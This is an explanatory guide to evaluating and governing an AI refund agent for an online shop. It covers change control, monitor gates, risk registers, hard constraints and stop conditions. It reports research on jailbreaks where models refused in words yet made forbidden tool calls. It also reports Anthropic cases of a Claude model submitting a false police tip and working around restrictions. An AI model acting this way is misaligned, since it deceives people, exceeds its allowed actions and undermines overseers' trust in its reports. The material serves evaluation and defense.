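Live tools and documents change by design. The order database changes every minute, so a digest of it would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The shop can instead pin the database's structure and the agent's access rights, and keep a copy of the test data. For the returns policy, it can have the agent read an approved copy instead of the live web page. The courier may replace its own agent without telling anyone, so for that agent the manifest can only record the date of the tests and some sample answers.

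The shop can monitor the parts it cannot pin. It could send the agent the same 50 invented cases every night, in a test account, and compare the results with those from the approved version. Fifty cases will reveal a model that has started to refuse all late returns, but probably not one that makes a new error once in a thousand cases. The shop should also ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to give notice of changes. TAIRC reports that a US government memorandum on buying AI calls for vendors to announce new AI features, and encourages a return to the earlier version if a new one fails performance standards.

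### Sorting the changes

TAIRC recommends fixing the rule for changes before the first change occurs. The timing matters because later on, someone will usually have a reason to want the change quickly, and it will be tempting to call it minor. (Some laws have their own concept of a substantial modification, which may apply as well.) For the refund agent, the rule could look like this:

| What the change requires | Examples |
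|---|---|
| No new test | A new deputy for the agent's owner; a new layout for the supervisors' screen; a replacement payment key with identical rights |
| Partial retest | A reworded rule on late returns; new error messages from the payment service; a lower refund limit |
| New admission decision | A different model; a new tool; a higher refund limit; memory that carries over between customers; a weaker prompt-injection filter; use for business customers |

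A change belongs in the top row only if it cannot affect what the agent reads, decides or can do. Someone still has to confirm this, which for the payment key means exporting the rights of the old and new keys and comparing them.

For a partial retest, the evaluators choose the tests that the change could affect and add all the tests for hard constraints. They include the hard-constraint tests because a language model's output depends on its instructions as a whole. A new sentence about late returns could unexpectedly make double payments more likely, and nobody can rule that out by reading the sentence. If the retest finds a new kind of failure, the change moves to the bottom row.

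The changes in the bottom row give the agent more power, remove a protection, or replace so much of the agent that the old results no longer describe it. After any of these changes, the operations manager decides again, using new evidence. When staff disagree about which row a change belongs in, or the vendor won't explain what it changed, the shop should choose the stricter treatment.

Reviewers should compare each new version with the last approved version, not just with the one before it. Ten small edits to the agent's instructions can add up to a different refund policy, even if none of them looked important. Rolling back to an approved version is usually safer than deploying a new one, but the old evidence applies only if the agent's tools and data still match the old manifest.

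A lower refund limit is in the middle row because, although it only restricts the agent further, it puts the agent in a situation it has not met before. When the payment service rejects a 180 euro refund that it used to accept, the agent might ask a supervisor, tell the customer that no refund is due, or try two payments of 90 euros.

### Judging a change from old logs

Zhao and colleagues studied how much an organisation can learn about a changed agent from logs of the unchanged one. In their main experiments, an agent carried out tasks by typing commands in an isolated test environment. A second model, the monitor, scored how risky each command looked, and a gate acted on the score. A stopping gate ends the run at the first command with a high risk score, while a retry gate refuses the command and lets the agent try something else. The researchers counted a run as harmful if the agent carried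 out a command that broke a written policy.

Their method goes through each logged run and applies the new gate to the recorded commands, up to the first point where it would act differently from the old one. Every run then falls into one of three groups. If the new gate never acts differently, the logged outcome stands. If it stops the run, the harm up to that point counts, and the organisation has to state what it assumes will happen afterwards. If the run would continue differently, the log cannot supply the outcome. The researchers then restore a saved copy of the environment from just before that point and run only the rest. The overall estimate is a simple sum:

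harm rate = (harmful unchanged runs + harmful stopped runs + harmful continued runs) ÷ all runs

The largest experiment used a log of 7,200 runs in which the gate had let every command through. The decision was whether to approve either of two retry gates. The approval rule, fixed in advance, required a harm rate of at most 25% and a success rate of at least 37%, both with 95% confidence.

The stricter gate left 4,271 runs unchanged, of which 387 were harmful. It intervened in the other 2,929. In 92 of these, it intervened at the last step, so the outcome was already final, and 23 of those 92 runs were harmful. The researchers reran the remaining 2,837 from saved copies and found 730 harmful. The estimated share of harmful runs is therefore (387 + 23 + 730) ÷ 7,200, or 15.8%. They also ran the agent live with this gate and measured 16.5%.

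| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate steps in | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, measured live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns and live | Reject | Approve |

The researchers could not settle either decision from the log alone, because the 25% limit lies inside both ranges. Each range runs from a low end, where the agent gives up after a refusal, to a high end, where it breaks the policy whenever it gets another chance. If the researchers had treated every refusal as the end of the run, they would have put the looser gate at 24.4% and wrongly approved it.

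The reruns needed 15% as many agent calls as the two full live tests, or 66% if the calls needed to produce the log are included. A smaller live test would usually have reached the same decisions with about half as many calls as the log and reruns together. The method saves money when the logs and saved copies already exist, as they might for an agent in daily use.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the log records. In a test of a stopping gate on 300 runs, researchers could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% if the log recorded the step at which each harm occurred. If it recorded only whether a run was harmful, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the gate would have stopped the run before or after the harm. For the shop, this means logging the time of every payment and refusal, not just how each case ended.

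The assumption about stopped runs can change the result considerably. In another log of 1,000 runs, a stopping gate had an estimated harm rate of 3.9%, and it ended 372 runs before any harm. If a share p of those later led to harm in some other way, the rate would be 0.039 + 0.372p. In the shop, stopped cases go to staff. If staff wrongly paid one in ten of them, the rate would almost double, to 7.6%.

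When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model, the old logs were no help because the new model reproduced none of the 99 logged runs. They would have had to match it with similar cases, accept very wide bounds or test it from the beginning. This is a good reason to put a different model in the bottom row of the shop's table.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes. An unannounced update to a tool, or to a model whose name stays the same, makes the old logs unrepresentative. The method further assumes that the agent doesn't know about the change in advance. When the researchers mentioned the stopping gate in the agent's instructions, the share of runs the gate ended was 7 percentage points higher than when they didn't mention it. If the shop lowers its limit and also adds the new limit to the instructions, the old logs can't predict the effect of changing the instructions.

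The evidence comes from one research team and two fairly small models of the same family, which were not trying to evade the gate. Live harm was higher than the estimate in all four comparisons of retry gates, by up to 0.8 percentage points. One of the four, in which an agent changed simulated airline bookings under written rules on cancellations, fees and compensation, is fairly close to the shop's case. The method predicted 597 harmful runs out of 1,200 for that agent, and 598 occurred live.

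Suppose the shop wants to lower its refund limit from 200 to 150 euros without changing the agent's instructions. In a log of 2,000 cases, perhaps 100 contain a refund between those amounts. The logged outcomes of the other 1,900 remain valid if nothing else has changed. The evaluators would restore each of the 100 cases in a test copy of the shop's systems, just before the payment, and see what the agent does when the payment service refuses.

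## The risk register and the residual risk

Once the shop has recorded exactly which agent it is deciding on, its staff can list what might go wrong. The risk register has one entry for each way the agent could cause harm. This is the entry for disclosing another customer's data:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent's reply to one customer contains another customer's name, address or order |
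| Cause | The agent opens the wrong record, for example because two customers share a name |
| People affected | The customer whose data leaves the shop, and the customer who receives it |
| Likelihood without the safeguard | 1 case in 200 |
| Severity | Usually minor, but grave if the recipient is trying to find the other person |
| Safeguard | A filter checks every reply and blocks personal data that does not belong to the recipient |
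| Evidence for the safeguard | A vendor test in which the filter stopped 90% of such replies |
| Residual risk | 1 case in 2,000, or about one disclosure a day |
| Owner | The head of customer service |
| Next review | Four weeks after launch, or sooner if the agent, the filter or the order database changes |

The scenario should be an event that someone could observe and count, rather than a general concern like "privacy". The cause has its own field because safeguards work against causes. A customer might also use prompt injection to make the agent open a stranger's record. The shop should give that a separate entry because it would call for a different safeguard.

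The customer whose address leaks may not have written to the shop and may never find out, so the shop can't measure disclosures by counting complaints.

Severity is hard to put in one word. Most recipients will delete the message, but one could be a violent former partner looking for the other customer. The entry should record both outcomes, because an average would not describe either accurately.

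The evidence field should also include the test date and the manifest digest. The owner has to keep the safeguard working and report when it fails.

### Measured and guessed figures

The staff calculate the residual risk from two of the other figures:

residual rate = rate without the filter × share of disclosures the filter misses

If the agent makes a disclosure in 1 of every 200 cases and the filter misses 10% of those disclosures, the residual risk is 1 disclosure in 2,000 cases. At 2,000 cases a day, the agent would make about one disclosure a day with the filter, or 365 a year, compared with ten a day without it.

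The shop measured the 2,000 cases by counting its mail. Its staff guessed the rate of 1 in 200 after watching a demonstration. The vendor measured the 90%, but on its own test messages, which may be very different from the shop's. The result of one a day is therefore mostly a guess, and the entry should label it as one. Evaluators can replace the guess with a test, although confirming a rate as low as 1 in 2,000 takes thousands of runs.

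The calculation also assumes that the filter stops 90% of the disclosures this agent makes. That assumption fails if the filter and the agent make the same mistakes. Suppose four of the ten daily disclosures involve customers who share a name. The agent looks up Anna Berg, opens the wrong Anna Berg's record and copies her address into the reply. If the filter also looks up customers by name, it finds that the address belongs to an Anna Berg and lets the message through. It misses all four of these and 10% of the other six, so 4.6 disclosures a day get through instead of one.

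A second filter would not help much if it also searched by name. The four shared-name cases would still get through, and the total would only fall from 4.6 to about 4.1 disclosures a day. If the two filters each stopped 90% independently, the shop would expect one disclosure every ten days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the usual reason for adding layers: if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. For this to work, the layers have to fail for different reasons.

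The same applies to human reviewers. *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), warns that a reviewer at the end of a process may miss an earlier error if the review screen does not show it. A supervisor who sees only the finished reply cannot tell that the address belongs to a different Anna Berg.

The shop would do better to remove the cause. The order database could give the agent only the record linked to the order number and verified email address in the open case. The filter would then be a second safeguard that relies on different information.

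### Who may accept the residual risk

The owner of a risk register entry should not be the person who accepts its residual risk. The head of customer service runs the refund agent and gains the most from it, so the operations manager should decide whether to accept the risk. The operations manager also makes the admission decision, much like the authorizing official in the NIST procedure.

The vendor can't accept the risk for the shop either. For drug development, Burugupalli and colleagues leave risk acceptance to the sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, and have its quality and governance staff approve the residual risk. Model providers are responsible for things like security updates and release documents.

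When an operations manager accepts one disclosure a day, the customers have no say. That decision would be hard to defend while the shop could still prevent many of the disclosures by narrowing the agent's access.

Accepting a risk also can't replace testing for it. When the manager accepts a risk, she judges that a known amount of harm is tolerable. If nobody has tested the filter on the shop's own cases, she doesn't know how much harm to expect, and her signature will make it look as if the risk has been assessed. She can order the test, hold back the agent, or approve a narrower use in which staff check the customer's identity and send each reply themselves.

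A failed test changes the residual risk the manager is asked to accept. If the shop's evaluators find that the filter stops 60% of disclosures, not 90%, the residual risk is four disclosures a day instead of one, and the staff have to correct the entry before anyone decides on it. The manager may still accept four a day if she has the authority and can give reasons. But she may not sign an entry that lists one a day and treat the failed test as part of the risk she accepted.

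*VITAL* divides its decision record into separate fields. One lists failed tests and conflicting findings, and how they affected the judgement. Another describes the uncertainties, and a third explains why the remaining risk was or was not acceptable. An auditor can then tell whether the manager knew about a failed test.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Many registers use a risk matrix, a grid with bands for likelihood on one side and bands for severity on the other. Staff choose a band for each, and often multiply the two band numbers to get a score. The shop's bands might look like this:

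| Band | How often in a year | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once | Under 10 euros |
| 2 | 1 to 10 times | 10 to 100 euros |
| 3 | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 1,000 euros |
| 4 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 euros |
| 5 | More than 1,000 times | Over 10,000 euros |

These bands are coarse. If the shop improved its filter and cut disclosures from 365 to 110 a year, the likelihood would stay in band 4 and the score would not change.

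The matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 110 refunds a year, and each one costs the shop 110 euros in staff time and lost business. The score is 4 × 3 = 12, and the yearly cost is 12,100 euros. Suppose it also approves 90 fraudulent claims a year, spread over several orders, at 900 euros each. The score is 3 × 3 = 9, but the yearly cost is 81,000 euros, almost seven times as much.

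The scores look more precise than they are. The band numbers only rank the bands, so multiplying them has no clear meaning, and a score of 12 doesn't mean a risk is a third worse than one scored 9.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a likely pattern for an agent that handles thousands of small cases. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014) and concluded that the structure of a matrix leads to arbitrary decisions.

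The matrix is quick, people without training in statistics can use it, and it gets them to discuss risks they might otherwise ignore. It can mislead, but so can exact figures based on guesses. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them. These are good reasons to use one for a first sorting, as long as the bands have numerical limits and the register keeps the original estimates. They do not justify approving an agent just because it scores 9 against a limit of 10.

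For the risks that could decide the outcome, the shop can use ranges instead:

| Estimate | Rate without the filter | Share the filter stops | Disclosures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1 |
| Central | 1 in 200 | 90% | 1 |
| Unfavourable | 1 in 50 | 70% | 12 |

The manager now sees that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one disclosure every ten days to 12 a day. The range also helps her decide what to test first. If the filter stops 90%, the result ranges from 0.2 to 4 a day depending on the agent's error rate. If the error rate is 1 in 200, the result ranges only from 0.5 to 3 a day depending on the filter. The evaluators should therefore test the error rate first. The ends of the range are still guesses, and people often make their ranges too narrow.

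A range around a daily average also leaves out rare bad days, so the shop can write a separate scenario for them. Suppose a faulty update mixes up the customer records, and for four hours the agent and the filter both use the wrong record in every case. If cases arrive evenly around the clock, this would cause 333 disclosures. If staff expect it once in 20 years, it adds an average of only 17 a year to the central estimate of 365, so it would barely show in a yearly average. A rule for stopping the agent could limit the damage when the filter fails in this way.

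### The register and the safety case

A risk register lists risks one at a time, so the reader has to judge whether the agent as a whole is safe enough. A safety case, like those English health IT manufacturers prepare, is a structured argument that the whole system is safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace this kind of argument to safety-critical industries.

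*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why their systems are safe enough. Its definition of these developers excludes companies that build products on such models, so the vendor and the shop would have to make their own argument that the refund agent is safe enough.

For disclosures, the shop's main claim could be that the agent rarely reveals another customer's data and that staff would quickly contain any failure. It would need to support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

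- The agent can open only the record linked to the current case. Staff have exported its permissions and tried to open other records.
- The filter stops most of the remaining disclosures, including those that involve shared names. Evaluators have tested it on the shop's own cases.
- Staff can stop the agent within minutes. They have timed a drill.

The safety case also has to include an argument for why these claims are enough together, which makes its assumptions easier to challenge. A critic can ask for the evidence on shared names, whereas in the register the same assumption is implicit in a figure of 90%.

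However, a safety case takes longer to write and update, and the people writing it want to reach a particular conclusion, so they may favour evidence that supports it. A register is easier to keep current and covers small risks that nobody would write an argument about. It makes sense for the shop to keep a register of all its risks and write short safety cases for the few that could stop the deployment.

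Safety cases may also be difficult to apply to AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety cases usually cover a system's intended use under stated conditions, not deliberate attacks. Some customers will try to cheat a refund agent, so the shop's safety case has to cover attacks too. Long also doubts that the method works for highly capable AI, because applying it soon raises unsolved scientific problems. That doubt is less serious for an agent with a narrow job and a payment limit that another system enforces.

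OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for a much harder problem, the training of frontier models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

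*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review planned under OpenAI's training safety guidelines. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

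The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September proposals would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but was not sure they would be enough. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine specific claims, such as whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat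 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The shop could write its own dissent report in an afternoon. A colleague who did not work on the disclosure entry could look for reasons why the 90% might be wrong, and would have a fair chance of noticing that some customers have the same name.

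### Matching the evidence to the risk

The shop can't investigate every risk this thoroughly. *VITAL*, which comes from staff at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the clinical research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, offers a method for deciding how much evidence an agent needs. It starts with a base score from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules over time. It then multiplies this score by three factors:

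risk score = base score × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The first two factors range from 1 to 1.5 and rise when actions are harder to undo or explain. Patient impact ranges from 1 to 3. The score puts the agent in one of five tiers, and each tier has its own minimum evidence package. Burugupalli and colleagues applied the method to four uses, two of them based on actual AstraZeneca systems:

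| Risk score | Tier | Uses in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Low | None |
| 5 to under 10 | Moderate | Ranking hospitals and clinics as trial sites (6.9) |
| 10 to under 20 | High | Analysing disease and treatment data (10.0); suggesting remedies for slow recruitment (11.7) |
| 20 to under 35 | Very high | Comparing trial designs (30.4) |
| Over 35 | Critical | None |

The tests for the agent that ranks trial sites include comparisons with past choices, expert judgement and checks that the ranking stays stable when data are missing. The agent that compares trial designs also needs independent verification of its calculation tools, review by independent clinicians and statisticians, and a record of every version of its assumptions and weights.

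Teams assign the base score before they count any safeguards, so the shop could not claim a lower tier by installing a filter. The base score also reflects what the agent could do if its controls failed, such as using an unrestricted payment key to pay any account.

The method also sets minimum tiers that override the calculated score. For example, an agent that only looks up information but affects direct patient care would score 1 × 3 = 3, which is low, but its minimum tier is very high.

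*VITAL* has some of the same weaknesses as a risk matrix. Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative and recalculated the four scores with two other sets. With the smaller multipliers, three of the four uses dropped a tier, and treatment analysis and recruitment swapped ranks, scoring 8.8 and 8.0. The method also assumes that the factors act separately, although an unexplained action may matter more when nobody can undo it.

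The choice of multipliers could change the refund agent's rating. The agent carries out approved actions within limits, which gives it a base score of 7. Nobody can take back a disclosure, so reversibility is 1.5. If its logs are complete, transparency is 1. The shop would have to replace patient impact with a measure of harm to customers, perhaps set at 1.25. The score is then 7 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.25 = 13.1, which is high. With the smaller multipliers, it is 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 1.1 = 9.6, which is moderate.

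Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions. Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12-to-18-month study in at least two organisations, which may measure whether independent assessors put the same agent in the same tier. Until there are results, the shop should choose the higher tier when a reasonable change in the multipliers would move the agent from one tier to another.

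## Hard constraints and stop conditions

For most entries in the risk register, the operations manager weighs the harm against the benefit. She may accept some wrongly refused refunds, for example, because staff can correct them later. Hard constraints are the few rules she doesn't weigh this way. Because a single breach in testing blocks approval, each constraint must be worded precisely enough for two people with the same records to agree on whether the agent broke it.

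### From a vague rule to a check

The rule "Protect customer data" is too vague to check. One evaluator might say the agent broke it by opening a stranger's record, while another might count only data that reached the wrong customer. To make the rule checkable, staff have to decide which action it covers, what information software needs to judge that action, and what happens if the check fails.

The refund agent gets customer data through a tool that opens records. Each call to the tool contains a customer number, and the shop's case system stores the customer number for the open case. The rule can therefore require the two numbers to match. Software compares them before the tool opens a record, and an auditor can repeat the comparison later from the log. The case system has to set its number itself, using the order number and the verified email address, because the check would be worthless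 if the agent could set it.

The shop could write all three of its hard constraints this way:

| Hard constraint | Check before the action | Check of the records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens only the customer record that belongs to the open case | The customer number in the tool call matches the one in the case | The access log shows no other records opened by the agent's account |
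| Refunds on one order never exceed 200 euros in total without a supervisor's approval | Earlier refunds plus the new one come to 200 euros or less, or a supervisor has approved this payment | Every order above 200 euros in the payment records has a matching approval |
| The agent never refunds the same purchase twice | The payment service has no completed or pending refund for this item | No item appears in two completed refunds |

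The check afterwards catches errors in the first check and actions that bypassed it.

Two copies of the agent can break the second rule by acting at the same time. Suppose a customer writes twice about one order, and a different copy handles each message. Each sees that the shop has refunded nothing so far, and each pays 150 euros. To prevent this, the payment service has to check the total and record the new payment in a single step, so that the second request waits for the first. To enforce the third rule, each request can carry a key made from the order and the item. If the agent tries again after a timeout, the payment service recognises the key and doesn't pay a second time.

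The three rules do not include an absolute ban on disclosing another customer's data in a reply. At the estimated one disclosure a day, the shop would have to reject the agent or get used to ignoring such a ban, so these disclosures stay in the register as a residual risk.

### Why the limit belongs in the tool

The shop could put these rules in the agent's instructions and test whether the agent follows them. However many tests it passes, they can't show that it will never break a rule. If the agent breaks a rule in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent tests is:

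(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent breaches a constraint in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a breach, the evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 2,000 cases a day, that could still mean two breaches a day. They would need about 2.2 million tests without a breach to bring the limit down to one a year. The calculation also assumes that real cases resemble the tests, but a customer who wants to cheat will look for something the evaluators didn't try.

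If the payment service rejects refunds over the limit, the result does not depend on the model's judgement. The evaluators still have to test the limit, but it is a few lines of ordinary code that give the same answer to the same request. They can try 200.00 and 200.01 euros, a negative amount, another currency, and two requests at once. They should also look for other ways the agent can give money away. If it can issue vouchers, the limit has to cover those too.

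Some rules are hard to enforce this way. Software can't determine whether a reply misleads a customer about their legal rights by comparing two numbers, because the answer depends on what the reply means. The shop can restrict replies about legal rights to approved wording or have staff check them. The evidence package should state that this protection is weaker than a numerical check.

### Policy Cards

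*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for an agent's rules that both people and software can read. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a target, and a condition, and it either allows the action, denies it, or requires escalation to a person. The file also lists the evidence that the system must log for each decision.

One of the paper's examples is a bank's payment agent. Its main rules are:

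| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is sufficiently trusted, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most 2,000, and the customer has paid this recipient before |
| Escalate | The risk score is 0.70 or more, the device has low trust, the location does not fit, the recipient partly matches a screening list, or a first payment to a recipient is 1,000 or more |
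| Deny | The customer has not passed the identity check, there is a sanctions match, the account is flagged for money laundering, or a tampering check has failed |

The log records which rule applied and the values behind it, such as the risk score and the result of the identity check. The bank keeps these entries for 90 days and reviews its risk detectors every 14 days. An exception to a rule needs an approver, a reason and an expiry time. Some breaches, such as a transfer without an identity check, trigger an immediate review.

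The example also shows how easily rules can leave gaps. A low-risk payment of 5,000 to a familiar recipient is too large for the first rule but doesn't meet the conditions for escalation or denial. A first payment of 500 to a new recipient also matches none of these rules. The paper prints only some of the card's rules, so others may cover these cases. Even so, every card needs a default for actions that match no rule, and refusing or escalating them is safer than allowing them. Every card also needs an order of priority, because a payment with a high risk score and a sanctions match fits two rules.

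Mavračić provides software that checks a card for missing sections, impossible dates and similar mistakes. None of the checks described in the paper would find a payment that no rule covers.

The paper reports no trials of agents working under these cards, so it offers no evidence that the cards prevent violations. It also leaves for future work the translation of the rules into languages that existing enforcement software can run. Mavračić also suggests that agents could read their own cards and check themselves. For a hard constraint, this self-checking would be little better than an instruction, because compliance would still depend on the model.

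### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's replies are poor evidence that it obeys a rule. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and medicine. Most of the requests were jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model drop its restrictions. Some instructions to the agent were neutral, some told it to check that each action was authorised, and some encouraged it to use its tools. The study collected 17,420 usable results in February 2026, 13,533 from harmful requests and the rest from legitimate ones.

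Fixed rules in software, not a judge model, determined whether each tool call was forbidden. The table shows how often the models made no forbidden call when they received a harmful request:

| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions | Instructions encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
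| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Safety instructions helped every model, but none reached 100%. Across the six models, 219 runs with safety instructions still ended with a refusal in the final text after the model had made a forbidden call. The mismatch was worst for GPT-5.2 when its instructions encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Anyone who read only its replies would have counted those 211 runs as safe.

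Some of these refusals may have been sincere. The model writes its final text after using the tools, so it may open a record, notice that the contents are sensitive, and decline to pass them on. In the shop, this would still break the first hard constraint, because the agent would have opened a record it had no right to see.

The percentages are a poor guide to which model to buy. Under neutral instructions, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs, so it could not have made a forbidden call in those runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. Newer models may also behave differently.

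Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. Under neutral instructions, the software reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models did not attempt noticeably fewer forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points.

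In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak, resolved not to help, and then tried to read four production passwords anyway. It reasoned that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. The controls blocked it, but an agent that reasons like this is dangerous wherever a control is missing. The shop should count blocked attempts as well as successful breaches. If blocked attempts rise after an update, the agent has become more dependent on its controls, even if no customer has been harmed yet.

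### What enforcement costs

Blocking an action can also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two fairly small models that handled simulated airline and retail customers. In one version, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model also planned each step and then, as a verifier, checked each proposed action against the written rules. The agent could revise rejected actions.

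| Model and task | Completed without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed without a breach, with verifier | Text processed, compared with no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

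Completion rates hardly changed, while the amount of text the models processed at least doubled. Strict enforcement could still reduce completion rates substantially, because the verifier let many violations through and most of the completed tasks still involved one. If it had blocked every violation and the agents had found no permitted alternative, almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's tasks would have counted as complete. The paper also reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, which is hard to reconcile with the small number of tasks completed without a violation.

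The verifier was a language model. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, but a hard constraint should not have such a fallback.

Many violations involved invented identifiers. When one simulated customer hesitated to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues propose that software should reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result, but they did not test this. The shop's check on customer numbers would block invented identifiers without a second model.

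Agents also need a next step after a refusal. In the study, they often repeated the same mistake or got stuck. The shop's refund tool should therefore do more than return an error. It could return a message that the amount needs a supervisor's approval and add the request to the supervisor's queue.

If 5% of the shop's cases needed one of those approvals, and each took three minutes, supervisors would spend five hours a day on them. The shop should include that time in its decision.

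### An act that nobody had ruled out

A list of prohibitions covers only what its writers thought of. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have done. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a real Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming that it had seen someone "matching the description" in the area.

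The claim was false, and Brinsa (2026) points out in *Safe, as They See It* that the page did not even contain a description. Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges that they "did not rule out form submissions" (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic says that this and the other cases had minimal real-world impact, but in this case the limited impact depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

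Adding "never submit a form" would fix this one omission. Defining what the agent may do would be safer, for example by letting it read any page but submit forms only on a test website. The shop can likewise give the agent a tool that replies only to the customer in the open case, instead of a general mail program with a list of forbidden recipients.

A permission can still be too broad. The reply tool limits who receives a message but not what it says, so the agent could promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Staff have to consider how someone could use each permitted tool to cause harm.

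In another of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). A browser tool that could not submit forms would have prevented this, but better wording would not have. Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The evaluators should therefore block the refund agent on purpose and watch what it tries next.

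### Stop conditions at three levels

The police tip also went unnoticed for 72 days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* reports that Claude sent it on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days later, on 7 October. Hard constraints limit what an agent can do, but an organisation also needs a way to halt the agent when a constraint fails or something unexpected happens.

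A usable stop condition has a signal, a threshold, a person or mechanism with the authority to stop the agent, a maximum delay, and a safe end state. The shop needs at least one for each level of activity:

| | Single run | Test campaign | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The payment service refuses a refund | A test affects something outside the test environment, such as a real payment | A separate check finds another customer's data in a sent reply |
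| Threshold | Two refusals in one case | One event | Two replies within an hour |
| Who or what stops it | The agent's scaffold | The test harness, or any evaluator | Software that withdraws the agent's access, or anyone on duty in customer service |
| Maximum delay | Before the next tool call | One minute | Five minutes |
| Safe end state | A member of staff takes over the case, and the agent can make no more payments in it | All tests stop, the test accounts lose access, and the logs are saved | The agent has no access to mail or payments, and new messages go to staff |

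A breach inside the test environment does not have to stop the campaign. If the agent makes a double payment with test money, the evaluators may want to continue and find out how often it happens. A double payment with real money is different, because every further test could do more damage. After Anthropic found the false tip, it ended the automated testing process that had produced it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

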